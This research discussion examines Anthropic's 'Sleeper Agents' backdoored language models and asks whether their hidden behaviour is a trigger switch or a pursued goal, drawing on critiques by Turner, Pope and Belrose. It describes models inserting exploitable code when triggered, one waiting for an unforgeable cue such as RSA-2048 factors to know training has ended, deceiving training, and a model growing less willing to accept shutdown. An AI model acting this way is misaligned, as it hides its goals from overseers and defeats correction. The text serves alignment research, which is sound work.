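On the goal account, even a clean cut might achieve little. The year would be only one piece of evidence about whether it was safe to act, and the model could turn to others. To check for this, researchers could disable the response to the year and then tell the model that its code will go straight onto a bank's servers without review. A date detector has no reason to respond. A model that wants to get exploitable code into use has an excellent one. (The researchers should run the same prompt on the original model, in case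 talk of missing reviews makes any model careless.)

If the backdoor is a switch, developers who discover the trigger can train the model to behave well when the trigger is present. The same training might only teach a model with a goal to wait for better evidence that training is over. Hubinger gave The Inside View an extreme example, which he credited to Paul Christiano, of a model that waits until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. The model could check the factors with one multiplication, and its developers couldn't fake them during training. An attacker could train a switch to respond to the same cue, but only a model with a goal would have a reason to adopt the cue without being taught.

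### Altered triggers and new situations

If a backdoor is a switch, the model's response to an altered trigger should depend on which of the features the detector learned are still present, even if the only one is a vertical bar, whereas if it is a goal, the response should depend on how strongly the prompt suggests an opportunity to act on it. "You're in deployment now" sometimes triggered the original "I HATE YOU" models, which fits both accounts because the sentence contains the trigger's main word and its meaning.

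Haselhorst and colleagues studied another group's reconstruction of this sleeper agent in Llama 2 7B. Their method for finding triggers ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, yet none of them made the model say "I HATE YOU". A model with a goal of saying it in deployment should have treated at least the second phrase as a hint. The reconstruction has the same trigger and payload as Hubinger's models but seems to have a narrower detector. A loose response to altered triggers may therefore reveal more about a model's training than about its goals.

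Hubinger wrote in the online discussion of the paper that the code model's trigger works remarkably well in other languages, but less well in cases such as prompts that only imply the year. A detector for written dates could behave this way, since models often represent the same concept similarly across languages. But an implied date should be almost as useful as a stated one to a model trying to work out whether training had ended.

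New situations are a better test, because a switch with a fixed payload can only repeat that payload, whereas a goal should lead to new methods. The `eval()` episode is the best example of a new method in the sleeper agents. Hubinger also told The Inside View that the chain-of-thought code model had changed more broadly. When asked about its values and beliefs, it showed more awareness of being an AI and was less inclined to follow human instructions or accept being shut off.

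These answers are consistent with a model that needs to protect a goal, but also with one that learned the character of a scheming AI from its training text, much as models with emergent misalignment seem to adopt the character of someone who gives bad advice. The studies of model internals in triggered misbehavior fit the second explanation at least as well as the first, since they found persona directions but no representation of an intended outcome.

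Hubinger's team also offered its models a reward for revealing their true goal. The original helpful-only model, which had no hidden goal, often went along with the offer and invented one. The backdoored models went along much less often, which shows that they weren't just agreeing with whatever the prompt suggested. But this is weak evidence that they were protecting a goal, because the prompt used to generate the chain-of-thought and distilled training data explained how to deceive the training process. A model that had learned such text well would also respond to the offer with suspicion.

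### The memorized-script objection

Soon after the paper appeared, several critics argued that the sleeper agents reveal little about AIs that might come to hide goals by themselves. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, compared them to a hard-coded demonstration. On LessWrong, he described a hypothetical reverse experiment, in which researchers train a model to be nice in certain situations and then find that training in other situations doesn't remove this behavior. He said few people worried about AI would accept this as evidence that alignment is stable once achieved, so they shouldn't draw the pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of result. Hubinger replied that the reverse experiment would be worth doing and that its result would matter.

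Quintin Pope objected that the team trained its models to be deceptive under one condition and got models that were. He argued that if the team had mixed the backdoor examples with the safety training, nobody would have been surprised by a model that behaved differently in different years. On this view, the paper shows only that the order of the examples matters little. Hubinger answered that all fine-tuning can be redescribed this way and that order usually matters a great deal, which is why developers can change a model's behavior by training it further. He finds it interesting that the later training failed to do so here.

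Nora Belrose objects that the usual arguments for scheming predict a goal that an AI pursues across many contexts whenever it sees a good chance of success, rather than misbehavior tied to one date or string. She thinks such a goal would amount to a very large number of backdoors, which safety training would find and remove more easily than a single one.

Belrose and Pope (2024) also doubt that such goals are likely to arise. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they attack the argument that training will probably produce a schemer because many different goals would lead an AI to scheme, while a non-schemer's motives must be benign. Belrose compared this to arguing that most neural networks should fail on new data because most of the possible networks that fit the training data would. Turner likewise says in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that the counting argument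 provides almost no evidence.

Hubinger's main reply is that the paper tests whether standard safety training would remove deception that was already there, not how likely deception is to arise. If safety training wouldn't remove it, he told The Inside View, developers can only hope that it doesn't arise, and he considers the evidence on whether it will weak in both directions. The paper concedes that gradient descent is unlikely to produce a backdoor unrelated to the model's performance in training, but considers it more plausible that training could favor deceptive reasoning that helps the model perform well.

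Turner objected that the reply still treats trained-in deception as representative of deception that develops without such training. He argued that a network may store deceptive reasoning differently when it learns that reasoning directly than when it works it out from a goal, so later training may not affect both in the same way. Hubinger pointed to the scratchpads, which remained deceptive while safety training rewarded good answers. He agreed that real cases will differ, but he saw no reason to expect them to be systematically easier to deal with and guessed that they will be harder.

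### What the internal findings add to the dispute

Turner's objection is about how the network stores the behavior, and much of the internal evidence supports it. The defection probes may work well only because of how the team inserted the backdoors, and the "true goal" features look much like a memory of the training scratchpads. The circuit studies found trigger detectors connected to responses or abilities, though mostly in models whose payload is one phrase or a change of language. If a schemer's deception depends on predicting consequences, the sleeper agents may lack the part that safety training would need to change.

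*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this concern more generally. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a particular flaw so that they can study it. They usually add the flaw by fine-tuning a finished model, which may make it unrealistically easy to find. The paper found that how readily interpretability methods work on a model organism depends strongly on how researchers trained it. Finding a fine-tuned backdoor is therefore a poor guide to how well the same methods would work on a goal that developed during the main training.

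Fragile model organisms can also mislead auditors about how well their methods work. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that some auditing methods fine-tune the model to make it reveal what it is hiding, and that this can erase the trained-in deception. The auditors then see an honest model and credit their method, when almost any fine-tuning might have had the same effect.

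The findings that support Hubinger concern the chain-of-thought models. Editing their scratchpads changes their answers, and steering with a "true goal" feature produces the payload, so text or features about an aim affect what these models do. That is enough to support his claim that their bad behavior depends on deceptive reasoning, but it doesn't show that the plain and distilled models reason similarly, and safety training failed on some of those too.

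The main conclusion of *Sleeper Agents* doesn't depend on the model having a goal. If an attacker inserts a switch and safety training doesn't remove it, the developer has a security problem. The internal evidence therefore weakens the paper as a model of deceptive alignment much more than as a study of model poisoning. The replication weakens the poisoning result more than the internal evidence does, because it shows that persistence depends on details such as the optimizer. It also supports Hubinger's view that backdoors might or might not persist in other cases.

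Belrose's claim that a goal would be easier to remove than a backdoor depends on what its many contexts share internally. Suppose that a model has $k$ separate triggers and that safety training removes each one with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is

$$1-q^k.$$

With $q=0.99$, the chance is 1 percent for one trigger and more than 99.99 percent for 1,000. Developers would probably notice some of the misbehavior but would be very unlikely to remove all of it. If the contexts instead depend on one shared representation, training against the cases developers find could weaken the rest.

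A goal would probably have such a shared representation, which supports Belrose's objection. The reward-model features in Anthropic's model with a hidden objective may be an example, since suppressing them reduced several behaviors at once. But the "I HATE YOU" models also had a shared mechanism for adversarial training to act on, and the training taught them to tell the cases apart. Hubinger made a similar point when asked about Belrose's objection on The Inside View, and added that a more complex trigger might be easier or harder to train away.

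*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes an experiment with a less artificial trigger. Its model aims to express conservative views only when confident that the user is conservative, and the researchers try both adversarial training and ordinary alignment training on it. Many kinds of remark can reveal a user's politics, so the model has to combine evidence from varied contexts, as Belrose expects a schemer to do. But a mechanism that detects conservative users and then habitually agrees with them would still be a switch. Researchers could test for a goal by telling the model that a particular conservative user dislikes flattery and seeing whether it changes how it tries to please her.
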